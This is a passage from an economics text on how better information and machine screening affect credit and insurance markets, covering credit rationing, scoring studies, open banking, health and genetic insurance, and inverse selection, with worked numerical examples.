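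Suppose 100 entrepreneurs each want to borrow $10,000 for a year and have no collateral. Eighty have a safe project, with a 95 per cent chance of returning $12,000. The other 20 have a risky project, with a 60 per cent chance of returning $17,000. Projects that fail return nothing, and banks can't tell the safe projects from the risky ones.

At an interest rate of 20 per cent, everyone applies and the bank gets back an average of $10,560 per loan, a return of 5.6 per cent. Above 20 per cent, a safe project can't cover the repayment, so only the risky entrepreneurs apply. At 25 per cent, the bank gets back $7,500 on average. Even at 70 per cent, the most a risky entrepreneur could pay, it gets back only $10,200. The bank's best rate is therefore 20 per cent, however many people want loans.

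Suppose depositors want a return of 5.6 per cent and supply enough money for 80 loans. Twenty applicants get no loan, although they look the same to the bank as the 80 who do. Offering to pay 25 per cent wouldn't help them, because only someone with a risky project would make that offer. Stiglitz and Weiss called this credit rationing. They added that a higher rate can lead borrowers to switch to riskier projects, a form of moral hazard.

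Asking for more collateral may not solve the problem. Stiglitz and Weiss pointed out that the people with the most to pledge may be rich because their past gambles paid off, and they may be the most willing to gamble again.

A score helps by separating the applicants. With a perfect score, banks would lend only to the 80 safe entrepreneurs, and competition would lower the rate to about 11 per cent. Suppose an imperfect score puts 70 applicants in a low-risk group, 66 of them safe, and the other 30 in a high-risk group, 14 of them safe. Banks can profitably lend to the low-risk group at about 13.5 per cent, but they cannot profitably lend to the high-risk group at any interest rate.

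| | No score | Imperfect score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans made | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Interest rate | 20% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| Safe projects funded | 64 | 66 | 80 |
| Total surplus | $48,000 | $54,000 | $67,200 |

The surplus is the projects' average return minus the $10,560 that depositors want back for each loan. The imperfect score raises the surplus and lowers the interest rate, even though banks make fewer loans. Researchers therefore can't use a score's improved accuracy in predicting default to tell whether people get more credit, or use the amount of credit to tell whether the surplus has risen.

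Stiglitz and Weiss called groups like the rejected 30 "redlined". They warned that banks may exclude a group even if its projects have higher total returns than other borrowers' projects, because a bank receives only the repayments.

The rationing result depends on entrepreneurs having to borrow. In *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets*, Stiglitz (1995) acknowledged later work showing that rationing would disappear from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs could sell shares instead. This objection matters less for consumer loans, since a household can't sell shares in itself.

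### A car lender that started scoring customers

Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, studied what happened when an American car lender adopted automated credit scoring. Its applicants had poor credit records and an average household income of about $28,000. Before June 2001, the company did not check their credit histories, and it required every buyer to make a down payment of at least $600.

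Once it had scores, the company raised this minimum down payment to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants and let safer applicants finance more expensive cars. Interest rates averaged almost 30 per cent and were at or near the legal maximum, so the company could not have charged risky borrowers much more interest. Raising down payments was an effective alternative. In related work on the same lender, Adams, Einav and Levin estimated that each extra $100 of required down payment reduced an applicant's chance of buying a car by 2 to 3 percentage points.

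An early version of the study, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (2009), compared loans made in 2000 with loans made in the year after the change. Profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, when the average loan was about $9,000, but the reasons differed between groups:

- Among high-risk applicants, the share who bought a car fell by more than half, from almost one in four. Defaults among those who did buy fell from 70 to 62 per cent, and profit per loan rose by $1,205.
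- Low-risk applicants were about as likely to buy as before, but they took larger loans. Profit per loan rose by $1,059.

The company kept much of the gain. Low-risk buyers paid an average of $1,125 more for cars that cost the company $431 more. They may still have been better off with a newer car, but the study measured profits, not the value to buyers. High-risk applicants who could not afford the larger down payment could no longer buy, although most buyers in that group had been defaulting.

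A before-and-after comparison at one company can't rule out other causes. The economy was weaker in the second period, but adjusting for this increased the estimated gain in profit per loan. Profits also rose at every dealership, as they would if a change at headquarters were responsible.

The early version found little evidence that scoring made dealerships' profits more alike. But the published article concluded that it did, which suggests that scores partly replaced local managers' judgement.

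### More accurate predictions

Researchers often measure a credit model's accuracy by the chance that it ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random borrower who repays. This measure, called the AUC, is 50 per cent for guesswork and 100 per cent for a perfect ranking.

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the traces people leave when they visit a website, such as their device type, email provider and the time of day, could predict default. It used more than 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay after delivery. Predictions based on these traces had an AUC of 69.6 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent for a credit-bureau score and 73.6 per cent for the two combined.

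Berg and colleagues found that the traces predicted default about as well for customers without a bureau score as for those with one. The traces could therefore help lenders assess people who have never borrowed, although some are easy to change once customers know that a lender uses them.

Newer research has examined bank-account records of income, spending and balances, which the industry calls cash-flow data. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a report from the American nonprofit FinRegLab, tested the effects of new data and machine learning separately and together. They built several models and compared their predictions with how people repaid accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. They also simulated a cautious lender that approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 3 per cent.

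| Model | AUC | Applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional statistics, credit-bureau data | 86.5% | 65.2% |
| Traditional statistics, bureau and bank-account data | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| Machine learning, credit-bureau data | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| Machine learning, bureau and bank-account data | 88.5% | 68.2% |

Machine learning improved accuracy much more than the bank-account data did. But the sample included few people with little or no credit history, for whom Zhao and Cochran expected the bank-account data to be most useful. *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data* (2025) examined loan applicants at a Malaysian lender, focusing on small and new businesses, which often lack a credit record. Bank-statement data improved every model tested, but the study included only 611 applicants.

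Language models have had mixed results so far. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) first asked a GPT model to act as a borrower with a given credit profile and predict whether it would repay. Its predictions had an AUC of 50.5 per cent on loans from the American platform LendingClub, barely better than guessing. This test used the simplest prompt, so it doesn't show how well language models can do at their best.

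Training a language model for the task works better. *LendNova* (2026) describes one that learned to predict default from the text of credit records. After six versions, its AUC was still 3.63 per cent below that of an industry model. Its main attraction is lower cost, because lenders normally pay for summarised bureau data and build a separate model for each task. It could therefore make sense for a small lender despite being slightly less accurate.

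### Who gets credit, and at what price

In FinRegLab's simulation, machine learning models raised approvals at cautious lenders, but the gain shrank as lenders accepted more risk. At lenders that accepted enough risk, the models reduced approvals and helped mainly by rejecting more of the people who went on to default. Zhao and Cochran did not model how lenders might change their interest rates.

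*Modernizing Access to Credit for Younger Entrepreneurs* (Hair, Howell and colleagues, 2025) studied actual lending decisions, using about 1.1 million applications and 74,000 loans from three financial technology companies. Small-business lenders in the United States rely heavily on the owner's personal credit score, which rewards a long history of repaying debt. Younger owners have had less time to build that history.

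One of these companies was a platform that sent each application to several of its 111 lenders, so Hair and colleagues could compare how different lenders treated the same applicant. To find out which lenders used bank statements, they checked whether adding data from the statements helped predict each lender's approvals. It did for 70 per cent of lenders.

When a lender used bank statements, the chance of approval for owners under 40 rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to older owners. The average chance of approval was about 20 per cent. The gain was larger for owners with low credit scores.

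Lenders that use bank statements might simply be less cautious. If they were taking bigger risks, the businesses of young owners who applied to them should have been more likely to fail. Hair and colleagues could not see how the platform's loans turned out, so they checked whether about 46,000 of the applicants' businesses survived. Those of young owners who had applied to these lenders were no more likely to fail. The result also held at another lender, which assigned applications to loan officers at random.

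Applicants whose bank statements made them look riskier did not have lower approval rates at these lenders, so the new data seem to have added loans rather than moved them from one group to another. Hair and colleagues noted that this depends on lenders being able to raise more money. In the Stiglitz–Weiss example, where there was only enough money for 80 loans, lending to one applicant could mean turning down another.

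A more accurate model can widen gaps in mortgage interest rates between groups of borrowers. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted default on American mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. Approvals would probably rise in every group, but average interest rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

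This can happen even if the model doesn't use race. Suppose an old model gives 200 borrowers the same 5 per cent risk of default, and a new one puts half at 2 per cent and half at 8 per cent. If people from one group more often have the financial circumstances that go with the higher risk, their average interest rate goes up. A model could also infer race from other data, but Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the change to the new model's greater flexibility in fitting the data.

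Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that American credit scores were much less precise for low-income and minority mortgage applicants than for others. This was mainly because their credit files contained little information, rather than because the model fit them poorly. A better algorithm can't recover information missing from a file, so these applicants may gain more from new data, such as bank statements, than from machine learning.

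Language models could add biases of their own. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to rate profiles in several settings, including an application for a $10,000 loan. The applicant's income, debts, savings and credit score stayed the same while race, sex, age, citizenship and education varied, so any difference in the loan ratings came from these personal details. The experiment shows a risk for lenders that hand decisions to a general-purpose model, but it doesn't show how any lender's own system behaves.

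The European Union's AI Act treats the use of AI to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it sets stricter requirements for things such as data quality and human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

### What happens to total surplus

A fall in defaults or a rise in the lender's profit doesn't prove that surplus has risen. A lender could eliminate defaults by refusing everyone, and it could increase its profit by charging borrowers more for the same loans. To measure surplus, researchers also need to know what a loan is worth to the borrower, which they usually have to infer from a model.

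Blattner and Nelson built a model of the mortgage market. They estimated that if credit scores were as precise for disadvantaged groups as for other applicants, the gap between the groups in misallocated credit would shrink by about half. Credit is misallocated when lenders refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who won't.

*The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* studied the opposite change, in which lenders lost information. In 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting past defaults for about 2.8 million people. Lenders could no longer distinguish these people from similar borrowers who had always repaid. The people with past defaults then borrowed more, while those who had always repaid borrowed less. Total borrowing fell, and the study's model implied that surplus fell too.

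The Chilean result suggests that credit records create surplus as well as redistribute it, but this may not be true of every improvement to a modern score. Removing a record of default deprives lenders of one of the most useful facts they can have, whereas the latest models add about 2 points to an AUC that is already high.

Some information about borrowers stays hidden even after a machine has scored them. Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2026) ran a randomised trial with a digital lender, reported in *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*. Some applicants had to pay a cash deposit before they could borrow, while others got the same offer without one. The lender returned the deposit in full, and the deposit did not change the borrower's incentive to repay.

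Fewer people took the loans that required a deposit, but those who did repaid substantially more, and the lender's profits rose. Some of the improvement came from deterring people the lender could already identify as risky. But among people with the same observable risk, those who accepted the deposit also repaid more. They differed in some way that the lender's data had missed, so adverse selection remained.

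The deposit may exclude a reliable borrower who has no spare cash, much as Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurance menu leaves low-risk customers with only partial cover. Li and Shimer's theory, in which lenders screen borrowers using both contract terms and data, may therefore describe digital lending better than a model in which data replace screening by contract terms.

### When one lender knows more than its rivals

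A better score can give one lender an advantage without making the market more competitive. Stiglitz and Weiss described banks that know which of their own customers are creditworthy, while competing banks do not. If a rival offers these customers a lower rate, their bank matches it only for the creditworthy ones. The rival ends up with the least profitable customers, so rivals seldom make such offers. This is the winner's curse again, except that here the rival knows it is competing against a better-informed bank.

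Open banking is meant to reduce banks' advantage in assessing borrowers. It lets customers tell their bank to share their transaction records with other companies, including financial technology (fintech) lenders. *Open banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) models a fintech that uses these records to assess borrowers. In the model, sharing promotes competition if it brings lenders closer together in screening ability, but can weaken competition if the fintech becomes much better at screening than the bank.

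A simple model of this kind shows both effects. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow $1,000. Ninety are good borrowers, who will pay up to 30 per cent interest and always repay. Ten are bad borrowers, who repay nothing. A bank and a fintech, which pay nothing for the money they lend, each test every applicant. Good borrowers always pass, and each lender detects some of the bad ones. The lenders then offer rates without seeing each other's test results.

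| Bad borrowers detected by the bank | Bad borrowers detected by the fintech | Bad borrowers who get a loan | Lenders' total profit | Average interest paid by a good borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 78% | $4,000 | $131 |
| 60% | 58% | 63% | $200 | $72 |
| 60% | 95% | 38% | $3,500 | $81 |

When the fintech detects only 20 per cent of bad borrowers, it has to bid cautiously, because the bank has already turned down many of the applicants it wins. The bank can therefore charge good borrowers more. If shared data raise the fintech's detection rate to 58 per cent, the two lenders compete hard and the average interest payment falls from $131 to $72.

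Now suppose the fintech could already detect 58 per cent of bad borrowers before customers shared their data, and sharing raises this to 95 per cent. Fewer bad borrowers get loans, but the bank now has to bid cautiously. Lenders' profit rises from $200 to $3,500, and good borrowers pay $81 instead of $72. Total surplus rises because lenders waste less on loans that no one repays, but both kinds of borrower are worse off.

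Zhiguo He and colleagues found that data sharing can leave all borrowers worse off even when it is voluntary, because lenders draw conclusions from each borrower's choice. Suppose nearly everyone shares, and 20 per cent of the few who refuse are bad borrowers, compared with 10 per cent of applicants overall. If one lender detects 60 per cent of the bad borrowers among those who refuse and the other detects 58 per cent, a good borrower who refuses for the sake of privacy pays about $153. Each good borrower would rather share and pay $81, although they would all pay $72 if sharing were impossible. The tenants who shared their bank records to avoid the highest rent faced a similar choice.

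### Evidence from shared bank data

Payment records appear to contain useful information about borrowers. In *FinTech Lending and Cashless Payments*, Ghosh, Vallee and Zeng (2025) found that borrowers who used cashless payments had better access to fintech loans and were less likely to default. The link was stronger for payment methods that recorded more precise information. Payment data also complemented other signs of a borrower's quality, which gives fintechs a reason to seek access to bank records.

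Ghosh and colleagues explained part of the result as signalling. A business that takes electronic payments has a harder time hiding money from its lender, so choosing them may show that the owner intends to repay. If all businesses had to share their records, lenders would get more data but could no longer learn anything from that choice.

Hair and colleagues relate their results to the debate on open banking and cite a 2025 study by Babina and colleagues. Babina and colleagues identified 49 countries with open-banking policies and found that adopting one led more fintechs to enter the market. In British data, consumers used open banking to get credit and financial advice, and small businesses formed new relationships with fintech lenders.

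These findings fit the version of He and colleagues' model in which sharing helps new lenders catch up. They don't rule out the version in which sharing harms borrowers, because a borrower can get a loan from a new lender and still pay more than they would if competition were stronger. In Babina and colleagues' own model, open banking increases competition for loans, but higher prices for customers who are costly to serve or who value their privacy partly offset the benefits.

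## What does precise risk prediction do to insurance?

Insurance is the hardest case for the claim that better information improves markets. A free, accurate test doesn't change how useful a used car is, but it can make insurance less valuable, because insurance depends on nobody knowing who will suffer the loss. As insurers predict losses better, they face less adverse selection, but their customers face more classification risk because each person's premium moves closer to their own expected losses.

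### Buying cover before and after a test

Suppose everyone has $40,000 and may develop an illness that costs $40,000 to treat. Half of them are low-risk, with a 10 per cent chance of the illness, and half are high-risk, with a 60 per cent chance. As in the car-theft example, satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth, and competition pushes premiums down to the expected payout.

The average risk is 35 per cent, so if people buy full cover before anyone knows their type, everyone pays $14,000 and keeps $26,000. If a public test reveals their types first, low-risk people pay $4,000 and keep $36,000, while high-risk people pay $24,000 and keep $16,000. People still keep $26,000 on average, but someone who hasn't yet seen their result has an even chance of keeping $36,000 or $16,000. With this degree of risk aversion, they value that gamble the same as a guaranteed $25,000.

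The test therefore makes everyone $1,000 worse off, judged before they know their results, even though it is free and accurate. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after a 1971 article in which Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can do harm if it arrives before people have insured themselves against the risk it reveals.

| What people know when they buy cover | Premium for full cover | Value of a person's position, judged beforehand |
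|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anyone's type | $14,000 | $26,000 |
| Everyone knows everyone's type | $4,000 or $24,000 | $25,000 |
| Customers know their own type, insurers don't | $24,000, with only partial cover for low-risk people | $24,460 |
| Everyone knows exactly who will fall ill | Nothing or $40,000 | $16,900 |

In the third row, insurers use a Rothschild–Stiglitz menu, which limits low-risk people to about $6,870 of cover. A test that gives insurers only the information their customers already have moves the market from the third row to the second, a gain of $540. A test that reveals something new to both sides moves the market from the first row to the second, a loss of $1,000. Perfect prediction is the worst case, because insuring against a certain loss costs as much as the loss.

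People may still choose to take the test, because a low-risk person gains $10,000 by showing an insurer a good result. Insurers then learn nearly everyone's risk, as happened with the tenants and their bank records, even though everyone would have voted to keep the test off the market before anyone was tested.

The example assumes that people can't use their results to stay healthy. If high-risk people could cut their chance of illness from 60 to 55 per cent, the public test would be worth having, because it would raise the value of a person's position to about $26,230. People would do better still if they could act on their results while insurers ignored the results. Everyone would then pay $13,000 and keep $27,000, but only if low-risk people kept buying full cover at more than three times the cost of their own risk.

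### Comparing the two losses

Jeff Ely warned in Cato Unbound that insurance might stop sharing risk. He argued that an insurance market can eliminate adverse selection or classification risk, but not both, which he called "a sort of conservation law."

Ely cited an early version of *Equilibria in Health Exchanges* (Handel, Hendel and Whinston, 2015), which measured both losses. The study used three years of medical claims and insurance choices to estimate the health risks and risk aversion of a large employer's staff. It then simulated an exchange, a regulated market in which insurers compete to sell standard plans. Everyone in the simulation had to buy either a basic plan covering about 60 per cent of medical costs or a generous one covering about 90 per cent.

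When insurers had to ignore customers' health, the generous plan attracted sicker people and became too expensive for the rest. Everyone ended up with the basic plan. A person with typical risk aversion would have paid $619 a year to be able to buy the generous plan at what it would cost if everyone had it.

Handel and colleagues then let insurers set a separate price for each quarter of customers, ranked from healthiest to sickest. This brought 10 per cent of people into the generous plan. But a 25-year-old who didn't know how their health would change would have paid $3,082 a year until age 65 to avoid this pricing. That is five times the loss from adverse selection and about half of average medical spending.

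| Health groups that insurers can price separately | People who buy the generous plan | Annual loss compared with ignoring health |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | $1,920 |
| 4 | 10% | $3,082 |
| 10 | 17% | $5,357 |
| 20 | 19% | $8,590 |
| 50 | 37% | $11,578 |
| Each person priced individually | 73% | $14,733 |

Individual prices eliminate adverse selection, and the 27 per cent who still choose the basic plan do so for other reasons. Yet the loss is greatest under these prices. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. The largest figures are hard to believe, since $14,733 is more than twice average medical spending, and Handel and colleagues warned that their measure of risk aversion can give implausible results when premiums change by very large amounts.

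Some people, such as managers, would prefer health-based prices. Managers' incomes rose steeply with age, so pricing by four health groups would have been worth $886 a year to them because it lowered their premiums while they were young and earning less. This advantage disappeared once insurers could also set prices by age. When prices depended on both age and health, the basic plan cost $126 a year for the healthiest quarter and $5,520 for the sickest quarter, even among 25- to 30-year-olds.

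Saving and borrowing can help people cope with a rise in premiums. In a simplified version of the model, they reduced the loss from classification risk from $3,352 to $1,540 a year. They also reduced the loss from adverse selection, from $765 to $269, so classification risk remained the larger problem.

An earlier study by Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney found a much smaller cost of classification risk. Handel and colleagues attributed the difference partly to that study's younger, healthier population and two-year horizon. In that study, premiums were also capped and people could switch to a cheap plan at any time, which limited how much a bad diagnosis could cost them.

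The comparison also depends on everyone having to buy insurance. In the main simulation, adverse selection could push people into the basic plan but couldn't leave them uninsured. Where insurance is voluntary, healthy people can drop out, and the loss from adverse selection could be much larger than $619.

### Sharing classification risk

One reply to Ely is that people can insure against becoming a bad risk. In the two-type example, everyone could pay $10,000 before the test, and those who tested as high-risk could receive $20,000. Everyone would then have $26,000 left after buying full cover at the price for their type. Insurers could therefore use the test without exposing anyone to classification risk.

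Handel and colleagues cited a 1995 article by John Cochrane that developed this idea for health insurance. Each year's policy would cover that year's medical bills and any rise in future premiums caused by the customer's health getting worse. In theory this gives complete protection, but both sides have to keep their commitments. If customers could delay the $10,000 payment until after the test, for example, those with good results would have a reason to leave without paying. People also have to sign up before the information exists, and nobody can buy insurance before birth against the genes they inherit. Handel and colleagues noted that there was little or no empirical research on how much long-term contracts would help.

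Governments can also share the risk by taxing low-risk people $10,000 and paying the money to high-risk people, which would leave everyone with $26,000 even if nobody had signed up before the test. Making everyone buy full cover at a single price would have the same result. Neither policy contradicts Ely's law, which applies to what a market can do without compulsion.

A third method, risk adjustment, uses health data to set payments between insurers rather than to set customers' premiums. A regulator takes money from insurers with healthier customers and gives it to those with sicker ones. Handel and colleagues simulated the formula proposed for the exchanges set up under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health-care law. In the simulation, the share of people in the generous plan rose from zero to 49 per cent, although insurers still had to ignore health when setting premiums.

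This was worth $349 a year to a typical person, more than half of the $619 lost to adverse selection. Larger payments would have brought 66 per cent of people into the generous plan, but would have cost the government $274 per person. The simulation assumed the regulator could observe everyone's health perfectly. In practice, insurers can collect more money by recording their customers as sicker than they are.

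### Why more patient data may not stop selection

*Data-Driven Incentive Alignment in Capitation Schemes* (Braverman and Chassang, 2021) argues that using big data for risk adjustment is unlikely to work, even though more facts about each patient should make payments more accurate. Its main example is Medicare Advantage, which lets people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, switch to private plans. The government pays each plan an estimate of what its patients will cost, so plans can profit by attracting patients whose costs the government overestimates, for example through targeted advertising.

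Braverman and Chassang cite Brown and colleagues (2014), who found that this selection cost the government more after it added variables to its payment formula. They also cite a study that argued the cost of selection may be overstated.

Detailed records divide patients into too many kinds for the government to estimate well what each kind costs. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient produce more than a million possible combinations. If the government has cost records for 100,000 people, it has no examples of most combinations and only one or two of many others. A private plan with some additional information can still find patients for whom the government pays it too much.

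Braverman and Chassang propose keeping the formula simple and correcting the payments afterwards. Suppose the government pays $10,000 for each patient with diabetes, and a private plan recruits mainly diabetics who exercise. If similar patients who stayed in the public plan cost $8,500, the government deducts $1,500 for each patient recruited. The private plan no longer gains from choosing patients who are cheap to treat, but it can still profit from a real advantage, such as being good at helping smokers quit.

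In the model, this correction divides patients efficiently if everyone agrees on which characteristics reflect a real advantage and the government has cost records that the private plan couldn't see when it was recruiting. The data then help detect selection after it has happened, even though they couldn't predict each patient's cost accurately.

### Drivers who agree to monitoring

In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a large American car insurer that offered new customers a discount if they plugged a tracking device into their car for up to six months. The device recorded things like speed, hard braking and night driving, and the insurer used the results to adjust later premiums. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

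Monitored drivers made fewer claims, partly because safer drivers chose to be monitored and partly because people drove more safely while monitored. To separate these effects, Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and used unmonitored drivers to allow for general trends. They estimated that safer driving reduced claims by about 30 per cent during a fully monitored period. This accounted for 64 per cent of the initial gap in claims between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and selection accounted for the rest.

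The scores also predicted claims after the device was removed. Drivers with scores in the best fifth made about 60 per cent fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, while those in the worst fifth made about 40 per cent more. The scores therefore captured differences that the insurer's existing data had missed. However, if some drivers also formed lasting good habits while they were monitored, the study would overstate the role of selection.

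Jin and Vasserman estimated that the programme raised total surplus by $13.30 a year per driver, including drivers who weren't monitored. Consumers gained $11.60 and the insurer gained $7.90, while its rivals lost $6.20, partly because they lost safe customers. Without the more careful driving, the total gain would have been only $4.80. Liability insurance was already compulsory, so better information about risk could do little to increase cover, and the amount people bought rose by only 0.28 per cent.

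So most of the benefit came from reducing moral hazard, and the programme is weak evidence that correcting adverse selection creates much surplus. The programme also didn't expose drivers to much classification risk. Drivers were only moderately averse to risk, and the insurer didn't raise its prices for people who refused monitoring.

Many drivers still refused monitoring because they disliked being tracked. The average driver would accept it only if they expected to gain at least $93. Many safe drivers therefore stayed in the unmonitored group, so refusing was not strong evidence of bad driving and the group didn't unravel.

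Because the insurer kept the scores to itself, it could charge safe drivers less than its rivals did and still earn a higher margin on them. Jin and Vasserman simulated what would happen if it had to share the scores.

| | Share of drivers monitored | Discount for signing up | Change in annual surplus per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual programme | 3.0% | 4.6% | – |
| Most profitable prices, private data | 4.4% | 22.1% | +$8.40 |
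| Most profitable prices, shared data | 3.4% | 8.3% | +$2.90 |

If rivals could see the scores, they would lure away the safest drivers with lower premiums. The insurer would then have less reason to pay people to sign up. A sharing rule would therefore lead to less monitoring than the insurer's most profitable prices would, but no less than in the actual programme. The simulation assumes that rivals don't start their own monitoring programmes. Jin and Vasserman suggest a compromise similar to a patent, in which the insurer keeps the data private for a limited time and then has to share them.

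### Rules on genetic data

Genetic tests create the same dilemma as the two-type example, because people are born with the risk and can't change it. Many governments have chosen to limit classification risk and accept some adverse selection.

In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act stops health insurers from using genetic information. It doesn't apply to life insurance, and *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) points out that life insurers can obtain medical records that may include test results. Some states have stricter rules. Canada and France prohibit insurers from using genetic information, and Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden generally do too, with exceptions for large policies or certain diseases.

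On 1 April 2026, Australia passed a ban on life insurers using adverse genetic test results, and it took effect on 8 October. Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) explains that the government didn't want people to avoid potentially life-saving tests for fear of losing access to insurance. Under an earlier voluntary agreement, insurers could still ask for results when someone wanted more than A$500,000 of life cover.

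According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), insurers now can't even ask whether someone has had or plans to have a genetic test. They can still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a relative, even if a genetic test contributed to the diagnosis.

Customers are allowed to volunteer a result as long as the insurer doesn't use it against them. For example, a man whose mother had Huntington's disease could show that he hadn't inherited it. If many people with good results did this to get lower premiums, insurers might have to charge everyone else more, which would weaken the ban. The law makes this less likely by forbidding insurers to offer incentives for disclosure.

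The Australian ban is too recent to show up in price or sales data, but a simulation suggests how such bans could affect a voluntary market. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024, updated May 2026) examines critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a customer is diagnosed with a listed disease. The study uses genetic and medical data on nearly 500,000 people in Britain to calculate each person's risk scores for common diseases. Each score combines the small effects of a million or more genetic variants. Consumers can already buy similar assessments, often for less than $150.

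In the simulations, customers knew their scores, but insurers could use only other information, such as age, smoking and family history. Men whom an insurer would treat as the same standard risk had an average 5.2 per cent chance of developing prostate cancer by 65. With the least accurate future scores projected in the study, some would know their risk was below 0.4 per cent, and others would know theirs was above 16.5 per cent.

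Azevedo and colleagues also modelled the market for a policy covering heart conditions, using American data. They set up the model so that 30 per cent of people bought the policy when nobody had a genetic score. When everyone had a score of today's accuracy, the share fell to 21.4 per cent. With the accuracy expected of future scores, it fell to zero, as premiums rose and lower-risk customers left, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

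Real markets show no sign of this yet, probably because few people have such scores. Azevedo and colleagues found little adverse selection if only 10 per cent of customers had them, however accurate the scores were. If half of customers had them, the scores expected in future could cause serious problems, especially for policies covering a single disease. People do act on genetic information when they have it. Azevedo and colleagues cite a 2010 study which found that carriers of the Huntington's variant were five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance.

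Long-term contracts can't easily solve this problem, because a customer can get a genetic score before buying one. Critical illness policies already protect people who become a worse risk later, since customers can usually renew until about age 65 at premiums agreed at the start.

A ban on using genetic data therefore does the least harm when people have to buy insurance, because people with good results can't leave. In a voluntary market, a ban may eventually hurt even the people it is meant to protect, since high-risk people gain nothing from it if insurers stop selling the policy. Azevedo and colleagues list three standard approaches to markets with adverse selection: leaving them alone, having the government provide the cover, and regulating competition between insurers. They don't recommend one for critical illness insurance, and say that designing the best policy will take more research.

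## What happens when the machine's owner knows more than the customer?

Customers with genetic scores can know more about their health than an insurer that has to ignore those scores. In inverse selection, an insurer or seller instead has enough data to know more about a customer's risk than the customer does. Inverse selection shows that information can improve without becoming more equal, although the case for machine screening usually treats the two as the same.

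Ely argued in Cato Unbound that one side can have an information advantage even when both see the same facts. Suppose a patient and a health insurer read the same genetic test result. Both learn that the patient is likely to develop a certain disease, but the premium depends on what the treatment will cost. Only the insurer has records of what care cost for thousands of people with the same genes. Ely expected such tests to shift the advantage from patients to insurers, and saw no way to tell whether this would make the market work better or worse.

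Companies that produce information also have a reason to keep access to it unequal. They cannot easily charge for a fact that everyone knows, so they sell exclusive access. Ely concluded that better information technology might require more regulation overall, because governments would also have to regulate the markets for information.

Gans warned that monitoring can also be one-sided. A delivery company that tracks its vans, for example, can produce the log that shows a driver parked for an hour and leave out the one that shows the road was closed. The driver may then be worse off than if nobody had kept records. In Cato Unbound, Gans cited police body cameras, which protect nobody if they can fail at a moment that suits the police. His solution, developed with the engineer Steve Mann, is for the people under surveillance to make their own recordings. Two independent records are harder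 to use selectively, so both sides can rely on them in a contract.

The seller can still have an information advantage after the sale. Ginger Zhe Jin (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Privacy*, pointed out that buyers who hand over personal data don't know how the seller will use them later. Victims of identity theft can rarely trace it to one of the hundreds of companies that held their data, so a seller can break a promise to be careful with little risk. Jin warned that this could create a lemons market in privacy, since a shop that protects its customers' data has no good way to prove it.

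### An insurer that knows the pattern

Economists modelled better-informed insurers before current AI. Villeneuve (2000) found in *The Consequences for a Monopolistic Insurance Firm of Evaluating Risk Better* that when a single insurer judges risk better than its customers, low-risk people get better cover than high-risk people. This is the reverse of Rothschild and Stiglitz's menu. Villeneuve (2005) extended the analysis to rival insurers in *Competition between insurers with superior information*.

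*Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models a market in which each side has part of the information. This example adds numbers to the model. A single insurer serves customers, half of whom have disciplined habits and half indulgent ones. Customers know their own habits, but the insurer doesn't. Half of all customers also have a physical vulnerability that nobody can observe. A customer's expected medical loss is $1,000, plus $1,000 if they have indulgent habits and $3,000 if they have the vulnerability.

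The insurer can see from its data how habits and vulnerability are related, which customers can't learn from their own experience. Indulgence may go with vulnerability, or people from unhealthy families may take more care of themselves. Customers know only that three such patterns are equally likely.

| Pattern | Indulgent customers who are vulnerable | Disciplined customers who are vulnerable | Expected loss, indulgent | Expected loss, disciplined |
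|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 6 | 5 in 6 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| B | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | $3,500 | $2,500 |
| C | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 | $4,500 | $1,500 |

Customers would pay up to $2,000 more than their expected loss for full cover, so insuring someone fully creates a surplus of $2,000. Partial cover reduces that surplus by $2,000 times the square of the uncovered share, or $500 for someone with half cover.

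If everyone knew the pattern, the insurer would face the usual screening problem. In pattern B, it would sell indulgent customers full cover and disciplined customers 75 per cent cover. It would also have to leave each indulgent customer a gain of $750, or they would choose the cheaper policy. In pattern C, where the groups differ more, disciplined customers would get only 25 per cent cover. If *Δ* is the gap in dollars between the two groups' expected losses, the insurer's average profit per customer is

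2,000 − *Δ*/2 + *Δ*²/16,000.

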